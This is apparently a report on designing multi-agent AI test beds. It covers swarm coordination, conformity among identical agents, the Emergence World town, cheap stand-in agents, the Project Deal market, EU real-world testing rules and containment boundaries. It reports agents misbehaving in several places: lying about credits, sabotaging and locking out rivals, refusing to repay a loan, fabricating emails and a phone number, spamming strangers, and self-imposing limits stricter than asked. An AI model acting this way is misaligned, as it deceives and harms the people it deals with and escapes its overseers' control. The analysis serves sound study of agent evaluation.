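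Programmers add work to a shared codebase through pull requests, proposed changes that somebody has to merge into the main version. The share merged by the end fell as the swarms grew, steeply for the two oldest models. At 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The newer models merged most of theirs.

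Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by having agents stay in their own files, rather than by cooperating better. Anthropic measured code sharing by taking, for each file an agent worked on, the proportion that other agents had written. It then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written more of the code. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another would score about 0.23, and one that never touched a shared file would score zero. An agent that works alone can run alongside 79 others without trouble, so these swarms grew without much more interaction between agents. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of sharing, though its sharing was high only relative to the other models. All the games were poor, with confusing interfaces and a pace that people could not follow.

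Adding agents is more likely to help when the work splits into independent parts. In another experiment, a swarm of 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, using a forum to coordinate. Running on Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Separate agents, each assigned to one part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the swarm's flaws lay outside the directories assigned to the separate agents. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The swarm's apparent advantage therefore came largely from its wider scope, not from its numbers or its forum. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, which is a good reason to use both.

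### Why copies are not varied participants

All the agents in each of these swarms ran on the same model, and they often made similar choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time named their branch (a separate line of work in the code) "mvp-game-loop". Agents with complete freedom to write short fiction repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a swarm told to make impressive things, over half of the agents built either ray tracers, which compute images by following rays of light, or compilers that can compile themselves, even though they could have told one another their plans. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

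Two agents can differ in their model, the program that runs it, and their context, which is everything they have been told or have done so far. If all three match, the agents draw their actions from the same probability distribution, so a thousandth copy adds another draw but no new temperament, strategy or blind spot.

The effect on risk can be large even if the average stays the same. Suppose that each of 1,000 buyers' agents has a 10% chance of misreading a certain kind of offer on a given day. If their errors are independent, about 100 buyers lose money every day. If all the agents stumble over the same wording, nobody loses anything on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth all 1,000 do. (This is also why 1,000 agents in one world don't count as 1,000 independent observations.)

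Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) tests a similar situation, in which four agents decide separately whether to use a resource that has room for two. If each tossed a coin, three or four would try to use it in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes, or 31% of the time. Small models overloaded the resource in 53.8% of cases and larger ones in 72.5%. The models were older ones, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the likely cause is that agents that reason alike make the same choice, which doesn't depend on the models' age.

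Using identical agents also makes collusion harder to study. Anthropic put three to eight identical sellers, with equal costs, in a pricing game. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listing. That could be tacit collusion, or the same model reaching the same answer from the same information. Running the sellers on different models would help separate the two explanations.

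Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its swarms did, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. A test bed can reproduce this by varying instructions, memories and information as well as models. But varied information has an effect only if the agents use it. In one experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to every agent favoured the worse option, while facts given only to individual agents favoured the better one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

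### Emergence World

Emergence World, the simulated society with live news and weather, is unusual because it combines variety, duration and scope. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town with more than 40 locations and 120 tools. About 30 tools are always available, for moving around, planning and sending messages. Others appear when they seem relevant or when an agent meets a condition, such as being at the library to do research or at the town hall to vote. Every agent has three kinds of memory: an automatic record of events, a diary that it writes and rereads, and notes on its relationship with each other agent.

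The agents can change the rules of their town. Anyone at the town hall may draft a proposal, which passes with 70% of the vote. Successful proposals can move shared resources, or punish, create or delete agents. Agents also need energy and die if they run out.

Akkil and colleagues started five worlds, each with ten agents and the same roles, resources and rules, which prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Four of the worlds each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. After 15 days, three agents were still alive in the mixed world. The table shows what happened to each model in its own world, and how its rate of violations (punches, thefts and arson) changed in the mixed one.

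| Model | Survivors in its own world, of 10 | Violations as a share of actions, own world | Violations as a share of actions, mixed world | Agents in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0.04% | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2 |

In the Grok world, the agents attacked one another and burned buildings, and all of them were dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents were almost peaceful, but they didn't coordinate or vote, and they also died out. The Gemini agents all survived but kept committing crimes. The Claude agents committed no crimes and cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues regard a share above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping.

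They also conclude more broadly from the last columns of the table that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. Their main evidence is that Grok's rate fell about tenfold among other models. But only three Grok agents lived in the mixed world, and one of them committed nine of their ten violations. The rise for Claude consists of three violations by one agent. Factors other than norms could also explain the drop in Grok's rate. In their own world, each Grok agent had nine violent neighbours, so many of their attacks may have been retaliation. And because that world ended so soon, the two rates may cover different stages of a society's life. The claim is plausible, and the experiment gives reason to test it, for instance by placing one Grok agent among nine peers of each kind and repeating every combination many times.

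The published evidence can't show whether three survivors in the mixed world was typical or whether six would have been just as likely. Akkil and colleagues ran each of the five configurations "several times" and report that the general pattern was consistent, but their figures come from one representative run per configuration. They make no statistical claims about the models and present their observations as illustrations. They also work for Emergence AI, which built the platform, and so have an interest in showing that such tests are needed. They have released prompts and logs, which lets others check the analysis.

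The study is stronger evidence that a test bed needs scope. The Claude world had no violence but the most proven deception of the five. In 18 verified cases, agents told others they had run out of credits and asked for some, though the town's ledger showed they still had credits to spend. A test bed without an economy and free speech would have given this population a perfect score. Offering tools isn't enough to create scope, though. Akkil and colleagues found that the share of the 117 ordinary tools used by at least three agents ranged from 21% in the GPT-5-mini world to 82% in the mixed one. Agents could also write new tools, but across all five worlds they added only two, which they used nine times in total.

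The evidence on duration is less consistent. The worlds had clearly diverged within the first week, and their broad outcomes were largely fixed by then, so a shorter and cheaper run might have been enough to distinguish them. But crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off, and a short run would have recorded only the rise.

The same problem can appear within hours. Anthropic had three copies of a model translate one program into three different languages on a shared machine. The copies did not know about one another at first, but they soon began to sabotage one another, and some locked their rivals out. Yet in some runs on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the winner later reversed the lockout and the agents agreed on a truce. Overall, 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. An observer who stopped at the lockout would have recorded a win by force. The right length for a run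 therefore depends on how long the slowest relevant process takes, such as retaliation, repair or the spread of a rumour. The best way to measure this is to run a pilot well past its expected end.

### Teams already at work

Teams of ten or even 80 agents are small compared with the largest that companies now use. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the system that solved this problem about fluid flow in September 2026. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, which makes almost 50 million possible pairs. The proof took 88 hours, and the agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. That is at most about 270 messages per agent, or three an hour. If each message went to only one agent, at least 94% of the pairs had no direct contact.

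Some production teams are smaller. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler for $20,000. Anthropic's swarms therefore roughly match everyday teams in size. Emergence World ran about four times as long as the Navier–Stokes effort.

The greater difference is in the agents' goals. OpenAI's agents all had one principal and one shared goal, and the company's staff steered them. Staff asked some groups for a proof and others for a disproof, encouraged different approaches, passed the best ideas between groups, and moved agents over from other problems once the Euler result looked promising. They had to create variety deliberately, as one would expect from Anthropic's findings on conformity. A market has no such manager, and its participants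 have reasons to mislead one another. A much smaller market such as Magentic Marketplace, with its 100 customers and 300 businesses, may therefore be a better guide to the laptop shop than ten thousand agents cooperating on mathematics.

Cost is the other obstacle to matching these numbers. OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The largest grant in the joint funding call is $1 million, and an experiment needs many worlds. Researchers outside the big companies who want thousands of agents will have to use cheaper ones.

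### Cheaper agents as stand-ins

Scale and fidelity conflict, and the Cooperative AI Foundation invites proposals for dealing with this. One option it lists is distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Some researchers go further and run the simulation without a language model. *GenWorld* (2026) simulates a Japanese city of about 200,000 people. If a language model chose each resident's next step every 15 minutes, one simulated day would take 19.2 million calls to the model. *GenWorld* instead asked a model in advance how various types of people would spend their time, and stored the answers in tables that can be looked up quickly. But residents can only choose from the listed activities, so they can't invent new behavior, such as a fraud.

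Even the routine choice of a cheaper model can change the result. Akkil and colleagues used the cheaper "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions for three of their four models, and larger versions might have produced different towns. In Anthropic's sabotage experiment, most runs on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, in contrast to the truces reached by Mythos 5. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) reports that models trained to reason preserved more dissent in group discussions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) provides the broadest evidence, with 9,115 runs on twelve models. Only one finding, that agents form conventions, was robust across its checks. A cheaper substitute may be good enough for studying conventions but useless for studying fraud.

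Several groups have tested stand-ins for the model directly. Flint and colleagues needed one to simulate their largest populations. Their agents had short memories and used only two words, so the researchers could record the model's probabilities for every possible memory. In tests, small groups run from these stored probabilities closely matched groups run on the model itself. This is about as good as a stand-in can get, but the method works only when researchers can list everything an agent might remember.

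Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, tested much larger populations. In each of eight rounds, their agents choose one of five responses to news of an imaginary chemical attack on a subway. Unusually, the team also ran the full simulation, in which every agent calls the language model in every round, to compare the stand-ins with it. They compared the group results using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

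One stand-in was a small model trained on the large model's answers. With 10,000 agents, its divergence was 0.166, and 49% of its agents ended with the same choice as their counterparts in the full simulation. With 10 million agents, the divergence rose to 0.264 and the share of matching agents fell to 41%. Part of this decline may be due to the language model, because Zheng and colleagues used a different one for populations of a million and above. But the error also rose where the language model stayed the same, from 10,000 to 100,000 agents and from one million to 10 million. Checking the stand-in only at small scale would therefore have overstated its accuracy at large scale.

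Zheng and colleagues' own method keeps the language model but asks it about only some of the agents, and the rest copy the answers of similar agents. The method also asks the model about a random sample of the copying agents and uses the errors it finds to correct the totals. At 10 million agents, this took about 210,000 calls instead of 80 million. The divergence was 0.094, although only 54% of the individual agents matched, so a population can be roughly right as a whole even when nearly half of its members are wrong. That may be accurate enough for estimating how many buyers will accept a price, but not for identifying which agent started a price war.

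Language models can also match people's collective behaviour without matching how individuals behave. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Levels of cooperation differed markedly among the nine models. The best match, a version of Llama 4, followed the human pattern, in which cooperation declined early and then held steady. But its agents varied too little. On a regular grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.07 among the agents and 0.17 among people. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done. A test bed for AI agents should be faithful to frontier agents rather than to people, but agents used in place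 of frontier agents could fail in the same way.

### When a stand-in is likely to work

Itkin offers a way to predict this before building the large simulation, based mainly on what each agent can see. If all agents respond to one public number, such as an average price, a simple average agent can replace them. The remaining error is sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N agents, so a hundredfold increase in population cuts it tenfold. If the agents instead belong to B communities, each with its own news, the error falls only as 1/√B, and adding agents to the same communities doesn't reduce it. If they respond to their own neighbours, the error depends on the shape of the network and may even grow.

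Another problem arises when each agent sees the public number with some private error. An agent that nearly always works when times look good can't work much more when they look even better, but it will work less when they look worse, so its misreadings don't cancel out. A larger population stops reducing the error beyond about v/m² agents, where m is the average change in an agent's response caused by misreading and v is the variance of that change. For agents built on DeepSeek, Itkin calculated this limit at about 29 agents for deciding whether to work and about 25,000 for deciding how much to spend.

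Itkin works alone, and the agents in these experiments make simple choices, but the argument is discouraging for the laptop shop. Haggling takes place in private between particular agents with their own histories, which is where substituting an average agent should work worst. *Physics of Agents* (2026) is a little more encouraging about networks. It covers 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on a DeepSeek model, whose opinions depended on those of their neighbours. Rules fitted to their behaviour on some questions captured the group's dynamics on held-out questions. Both sets of questions used the same network, however, so the result doesn't show that the rules would carry over to a larger one.

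All of these tests involve agents that choose from a short menu. To replace frontier agents in the shop, a researcher would need to run them and their substitutes in identical worlds of perhaps 10, 20 and 40 agents. Giving both kinds the same conversation histories would show how often each bluffs, accepts an offer or proposes a secret deal. Letting each kind then play out its own worlds would show whether prices, the frequency of secret deals and the variation between worlds also match. Both comparisons are needed because small individual differences can add up over many exchanges, and large ones can cancel out in an average.

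The outcome must depend on the agents' behaviour. Itkin examined a simulated economy that others had praised for reproducing the known link between output and unemployment. Agents that tossed a coin to decide whether to work produced an even stronger link, because the simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people at work. Running a few worlds of the shop with random agents would be an easy way to detect an outcome that doesn't depend on behaviour.

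The stand-in also needs to respond correctly to a change in the rules. If removing the buyers' private channel halves the number of secret deals among frontier agents but hardly changes it among the cheaper stand-ins, the stand-ins can't be used to study private channels, even if they get the average price right. Before moving to thousands of agents, the researcher should use the smaller worlds to predict the results with 80 frontier agents, then test the prediction by running those 80. During the large simulation, the researcher can pick random moments and ask a frontier agent what it would do in the stand-in's place, without carrying out its answer. These checks, like those of Zheng and colleagues, would show how often the two kinds of agent choose differently. They would not catch a strategy that only a whole population of frontier agents would develop, for which a few dozen frontier agents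 are better evidence than 10,000 stand-ins.

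## Stakes that are real but small

A simulated student in the laptop shop has only the wishes the researcher wrote down, while a real one may already own the same model, dislike its keyboard or regret the purchase the next morning. No researcher could list every such possibility in advance. Economists have also long found that people tend to name higher sums when they only imagine paying than when they have to pay, so an agent whose price limit comes from an imaginary purchase will bargain with the wrong limit.

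Real losses also make people check what their agents did. A student who has overpaid by €50 has a reason to read the transcript and complain. If the €50 is imaginary, an agent could keep giving money away without anybody noticing.

The researcher still has to keep the losses small. The test is meant to find out what the agents do, so nobody can promise participants beforehand that the agents won't cause ruinous losses. Large sums would also spoil the data, because staff who saw a student's savings disappearing would step in, and the records would then mostly reflect how the staff behave under pressure.

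The limit has to cover the worst case, because agents running on the same model can all make the same mistake at once. A researcher who has promised to reimburse 50 students for losses of up to €400 each therefore needs €20,000 in reserve.

### Ways to limit the damage

Six measures do most of the work, and each of them makes the test a little less like ordinary life.

| Measure | In the laptop shop | Drawback |
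|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The payment account rejects anything above €400 | Rules out expensive goods, over which people bargain harder |
| Consenting participants | The student, the firm and the shop's owner agree to the terms beforehand | Volunteers may differ from other customers |
| Reversible actions | The buyer can return the laptop within two weeks | People worry less about mistakes they can undo |
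| Delayed execution | The agents agree on Monday, and the laptop changes hands on Friday | Can't test quick transactions, such as resale within minutes |
| Compensation | The researcher refunds losses caused by a malfunction | People who expect a full refund stop caring about the price |
| A named person who can cancel | One member of staff can void any sale before Friday | Removes outcomes that the agents produced |

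A spending cap protects only the buyers. The seller's agent could still sell a €400 laptop for €5, so the owner needs a minimum price. Both limits belong in the payment system, because an agent can misread or forget a limit that appears only in its instructions.

The four days between agreement and delivery give time to cancel bad sales, but they are of little use if everyone assumes that somebody else is checking, so one named person should do it. If that person cancels the worst sales and the researcher analyses only the rest, the agents will look like better negotiators than they are. The cancelled sales should therefore stay in the data, with a note of who cancelled them and why. Agents that know about the delay may also treat their promises as provisional, which would matter in a study of whether the two buyers' agents stick to a secret deal.

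Compensation needs the most care. If researchers promise to refund every bad bargain, participants no longer have real money at stake. Researchers can avoid this by refunding only losses that no reasonable participant agreed to risk, such as a payment that exceeded the cap. Participants who got a poor price would bear that loss themselves.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a second-hand goods market that used several of these measures. The company ran it for a week in December 2025 with 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office. It is one of the few experiments so far in which many agents acted for different people who would live with the results.

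Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each volunteer had a budget of $100, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus their earnings and minus their spending. The agents traded in the workplace chat program Slack. Software called on them in random order, and on its turn, each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents haggled in ordinary language, with no set procedure. Nobody could approve or stop a deal while the market was open, which Anthropic does not recommend for real deployments.

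In the market that counted, over 500 items were on offer, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The volunteers then met and exchanged the goods. One volunteer's agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. In a simulation, this purchase would probably have counted as a success, because the board matched the buyer's tastes so well. Another volunteer's agent arranged for a colleague to spend a day with her dog. During that negotiation, one of the agents said it had replied slowly because it had been busy moving into a new home.

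The company ran four copies of the market at once and honoured the trades from only one. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The volunteers could watch one market of each kind on Slack. They learned which market was real only after they had seen the results of all four and answered a survey about them.

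Experimental economists use a similar method when they ask people to make several choices and pay them for only one. Someone who doesn't know which choice will count does best to take all of them seriously. In Project Deal, the volunteers gave their instructions before trading began, and the same instructions went into every market, so they could not save their effort for the real one. They also answered the survey more seriously than they would have if they had known that three of the four bundles of goods were imaginary. The drawback is a weaker incentive. For someone who thinks the four markets are equally likely to count, a $12 purchase has the same expected cost as a certain $3 purchase.

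Honouring only one market also protected the volunteers. The company had not told them that it was comparing models, so they had not agreed to risk having a weaker negotiator. But everyone had Opus in the market it honoured, so nobody lost real money because of the comparison.

A random draw decided who got which model, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to come from the people or their belongings. The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

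| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price effects are about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. Some individual gaps were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. On average, Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for the same item, so part of it probably reflects differences in what the two kinds of buyer bought. Anthropic also warns that the price effects may be overestimated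 if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades, although finding a keener buyer is as useful to the person an agent represents as haggling well.

Volunteers rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage.

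The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence on prices. A split of 17 to 11 could easily arise by chance, but one would also expect it if most people mildly preferred the Opus result. An average of 4 on a scale with unfairness at both ends can come from deals that were all balanced or from unfair deals in opposite directions that cancelled out. The small stakes may also be part of the explanation, since a loss of $2.50 on a used toy gives nobody much reason to investigate, whereas someone who overpaid by an eighth for a car might well find out. The finding is most worrying for markets with many small purchases, where such losses could add up unnoticed.

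Instructions mattered less than the model. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After allowing for this, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who asked for it did not pay less. These results are weaker evidence than the comparison of models because people chose their own bargaining style.

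The volunteers were colleagues at an AI company, and one of them told Claude that it was important to be thought of as nice. Strangers would have less reason to hold back. The $100 was also a gift, which people tend to spend more freely than their own earnings. All the agents came from one company. It sells both models, and it benefits if customers believe the stronger one is worth paying for. The market was not especially competitive, and the company did not set out to test whether agents could trick or manipulate one another. Project Deal is therefore good evidence that agents can complete ordinary sales for real people, and fairly good evidence that a stronger agent gets better terms. It does little to help predict whether the buyers' agents in the laptop shop would collude.

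### People who never agreed to take part

Everyone who traded in Project Deal had volunteered. The AI Village has affected people outside the project, because its agents have emailed strangers. Its agents also misreported a charity's rejection as an endorsement.

In autumn 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of the emails contained errors or fabrications. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. The organiser, a US non-profit called Sage, had not yet forbidden such emails.

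On 22 December, AI Digest gave ten agents the goal of performing random acts of kindness. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that it was welcome. AI Digest's record of that week, *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), includes an AI-written summary, with a warning that it may contain mistakes. According to this summary, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. They checked carefully that each email had gone out, but hardly anyone confirmed that it was welcome. One agent found developers' addresses in the public records of their code changes, even when their profiles hid the addresses.

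On Christmas Day, the programmer Dan Abramov replied that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'", and Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, wrote "Stop." Rob Pike, who helped create the language Go, reacted furiously in public. The next day, the organisers banned unsolicited emails. The agents then began preparing contributions to other people's software projects, and 37 minutes after the first ban the organisers also banned them from commenting or proposing changes on the code-sharing site GitHub.

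The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed the email to Pike from the Village's public logs. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025), he argues that, regardless of the errors in the emails, the organisers should not have let agents take up strangers' time without a person reviewing each message. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, replied that the emails had probably wasted very little time, but that the organisers should have changed the rules when the agents began writing to charities. He also said that people had reacted more negatively than the team had predicted.

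If 300 people each spend a minute on an unwanted email, the total is five hours, which is not much for a project that has run for over a year. But a few recipients were far angrier than a lost minute would explain, which the organisers had not foreseen. The agents were even worse at judging the emails' effect, taking one warm reply as a sign that the campaign was working. Before letting agents contact strangers, researchers would do better to ask some people like the intended recipients how they would feel about being contacted.

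Under the Village's current, stricter system, agents must request approval before they contact real people or post on websites meant for people (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). They submit the recipient and the text, and staff approve the request only if they expect the message to be of substantial value to the recipient. The organisers adopted this rule after seeing that agents often overestimated or ignored that value. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote to them first or to contact AI agents outside the Village.

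The system relies on the agents' obedience. Willison pointed out that an agent with an ordinary computer and internet access could open a new email account elsewhere, and preventing that requires containment. A rule about messages also does not prevent other kinds of harm. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes an agent that accepted a loan of 5,000 units while trying to earn play money on the prediction site Manifold. The agent then refused to repay the loan and bet against repayment in a market on whether it would repay. Because the money was not real, the incident exposed this behavior while doing little harm.

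Restrictions can also reduce what a test reveals. AI Village reported in late summer 2026 that agents on GPT-5.6 models had begun imposing stricter limits on themselves than their prompts required. One filled its memory with rules against bothering anyone, although its goal was to contact other AI agents. Its silence after that is weak evidence of how it would treat strangers if left to its own judgement.

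Most of the measures that protected the volunteers in Project Deal do little for strangers who receive emails from agents. A spending cap does not limit how much of people's attention an agent takes up, and reading an email cannot be undone. The Village's messages also carried a notice that conversations with the agents are public by default, so a recipient's complaint could be made public if they wrote back. It is better for agents to contact only people who have asked to be contacted. The Village's agents built a web form for such requests in December 2025, after a community member suggested it, but the organisers did not approve it before the week ended.

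When the affected outsider is a company, researchers can at least notify it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, though it made up a phone number for Apple's review process. The researchers told Apple about the results four weeks before publishing them, because app stores may soon have to handle large numbers of such submissions. The notice gave Apple time to prepare, but Apple had already processed the app by then.

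### A hundred cars in the rush hour

Researchers in other fields have had to protect bystanders from much worse than unwanted email. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of US universities working with carmakers and Tennessee's transport department, put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. On a crowded road, a driver who brakes slightly too hard makes the next driver brake harder still, and this can grow into a traffic jam with no visible cause. The experimental cars were meant to smooth out these waves by driving at a steadier speed. A central planner sent them target speeds over the mobile network, and a controller in each car adjusted the car's speed using its own sensors.

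A person sat at the wheel of every car, steered, and could take back control by braking. The automation controlled only speed and following distance. In some of the cars, it only changed the settings of the manufacturer's adaptive cruise control, as a driver would by pressing the buttons, and that system still kept a safe distance from the car ahead. The researchers had also worked up to the open road in stages. Some of them had earlier shown on a closed track, with about 20 cars, that a single automated car could calm the traffic behind it.

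The commuters around the 100 test cars had not signed consent forms and could hardly avoid the experiment except by taking another road. The cars drove much as cautious human drivers do, so sharing the road with one should have added little to the ordinary danger of the trip. In Project Deal, the stakes were limited by the size of the possible loss, since even the worst deal would have cost someone a modest sum. A motorway crash can kill, so the researchers could keep the stakes moderate only by making serious harm very unlikely. Agents that control machines will usually need the same protection. It is harder to provide for language-model agents, because engineers can't list their possible actions as easily as those of a cruise control.

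### The European rules for real-world tests

Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets conditions for testing high-risk AI systems on real people before release, outside the "regulatory sandboxes" in which an authority supervises development. High-risk systems are either intended for uses listed in Annex III, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, or covered by the product-safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as the one on toys.

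Before the test, the company must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. Where national law allows it, 30 days without an answer count as approval. The company must also register the test and get informed consent from the participants. The EU AI Act's *Article 61* requires the company to tell them, before they consent, about the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience they may face. The law makes an exception for police systems when asking for consent would prevent the test. In that case, the test must have no negative effect on the people concerned, and the company must delete their personal data afterwards.

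The test may last only as long as its aims require, and no more than six months. The company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people with the authority to act must oversee the test and be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason, and can have their data deleted. After a serious incident, the company must report it and fix the problem immediately, or else suspend or end the test. The company is also liable for damage under ordinary liability laws.

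These rules would probably not have applied to Project Deal or the AI Village, even in Europe, because selling a used snowboard and writing thank-you notes are not on the list of high-risk uses. They would apply to a test in which agents select job applicants. The rules are still a useful standard for other experiments. The Village has run since April 2025, which is longer than the law would allow for a single test. Project Deal was short enough, but it compared models secretly, which would be hard to reconcile with the duty to explain a test's aims. The company could have told the volunteers that their agents might differ in strength and that only one market would count, without revealing which one, and still kept most of its method.

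Two of the conditions are hard to reconcile with real stakes. If participants can leave as soon as they see a bad price, or if staff can disregard any sale, an agent's agreement no longer binds anyone. Under the law, leaving does not affect what has already happened, so a researcher could set a fixed time at which each sale becomes final. Another weakness is that the law requires consent from the "subjects" of a test, whom it defines as the people who participate in it, so the requirement would probably not cover a stranger who receives an unexpected email from an agent.

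Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. An amending law that took effect a few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended the article to the products in Section A of Annex I and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the new dates for those duties, which are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Until December 2027, therefore, a company that tests a hiring system on consenting applicants appears to face stricter conditions under the AI Act than one that puts the system on sale.

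The amendment created separate rules for products under Section B of Annex I, which include cars, trains and aircraft. The EU AI Act's *Article 60a* lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of these products and requires those that do to adopt a framework for them. Most of the conditions still apply, including consent, time limits and qualified oversight, but people no longer have to be able to reverse the system's decisions, perhaps because some actions, such as a car braking, can't be undone. A European version of the Nashville test could use this route only in a country that had adopted such a framework.

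## Containment of the agents

Containment means preventing every effect that an experiment is not allowed to have. Suppose the student's agent in the laptop shop pays €390 for a machine worth €340. The student loses €50 but had agreed to run that risk, so the loss is part of the experiment's stakes. If the agent instead finds €400 too little and writes to the student's parents for more, containment has failed even if nobody loses money, because neither the parents nor the researcher agreed to it.

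A test can have low stakes and poor containment. Practice problems in computer security put nobody's property at risk as long as the agents work only on the problems, but in July 2026, agents working on such problems at OpenAI attacked a real company. Project Deal was closer to the opposite case, because real goods were at stake, but items such as a snowboard changed owners only when a person handed them over.

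### Three boundaries

In a multi-agent test, one boundary separates the agents from the outside world, meaning every person and system with no part in the test. A second separates them from the evaluation machinery, which consists of the scorer, the records, any hidden answers, and the controls that start and stop a run. Other boundaries separate the agents from each other.

The boundary between agents exists only in multi-agent tests, and it is the hardest boundary to draw. A designer can forbid all contact with the scorer, but agents in the same world are supposed to interact, so the designer must allow some messages and block others. In the shop, each buyer's agent may write to the seller's agent, but in the version without a private channel, the buyers' agents may not write to each other. No agent may contact an agent in another copy of the shop.

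Agents in the same world probably can't be completely sealed off from one another if that world contains a market. Anything that one agent can change and another can observe can carry a message, and prices are meant to be observed. Anthropic's identical sellers, for example, matched prices through a public listing that was part of their market. Separate copies of a world don't need to interact, so complete separation between them is a sensible aim. But the copies often run on the same computers, so the designer has to check every component they share.

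If information leaks between worlds, runs that the researcher counts as separate evidence may have influenced one another. The agents can also pool what they discover, so a barrier strong enough to contain any one of them may not contain the group.

### Levels of isolation

Designers can choose how much of the outside world the agents may reach. The table gives four common levels. An allow-list is a list of approved services, with everything else blocked.

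| Level | In the laptop shop | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed simulation | Website, bank and customers exist only in the researcher's software | Control, and an identical start for every run | Whatever the designer did not think of |
| Recorded copies of websites | Agents can also search saved pages from real review and price-comparison sites | Real wording, layout and clutter | Replies, new events and any page that nobody saved |
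| Allow-listed services | Agents can also use a real payment service and a real courier | Real delays, errors and confirmations from those services | The rest of the web, and the certainty that mistakes stay inside |
| Open internet | Agents can visit any site and write to anyone | Strangers, other companies' agents and surprises | Control over effects, and exact repetition |

A test bed can mix levels, as Emergence World does with its live news and weather. If the researcher's own software fetches this material, the agents need no outside connection.

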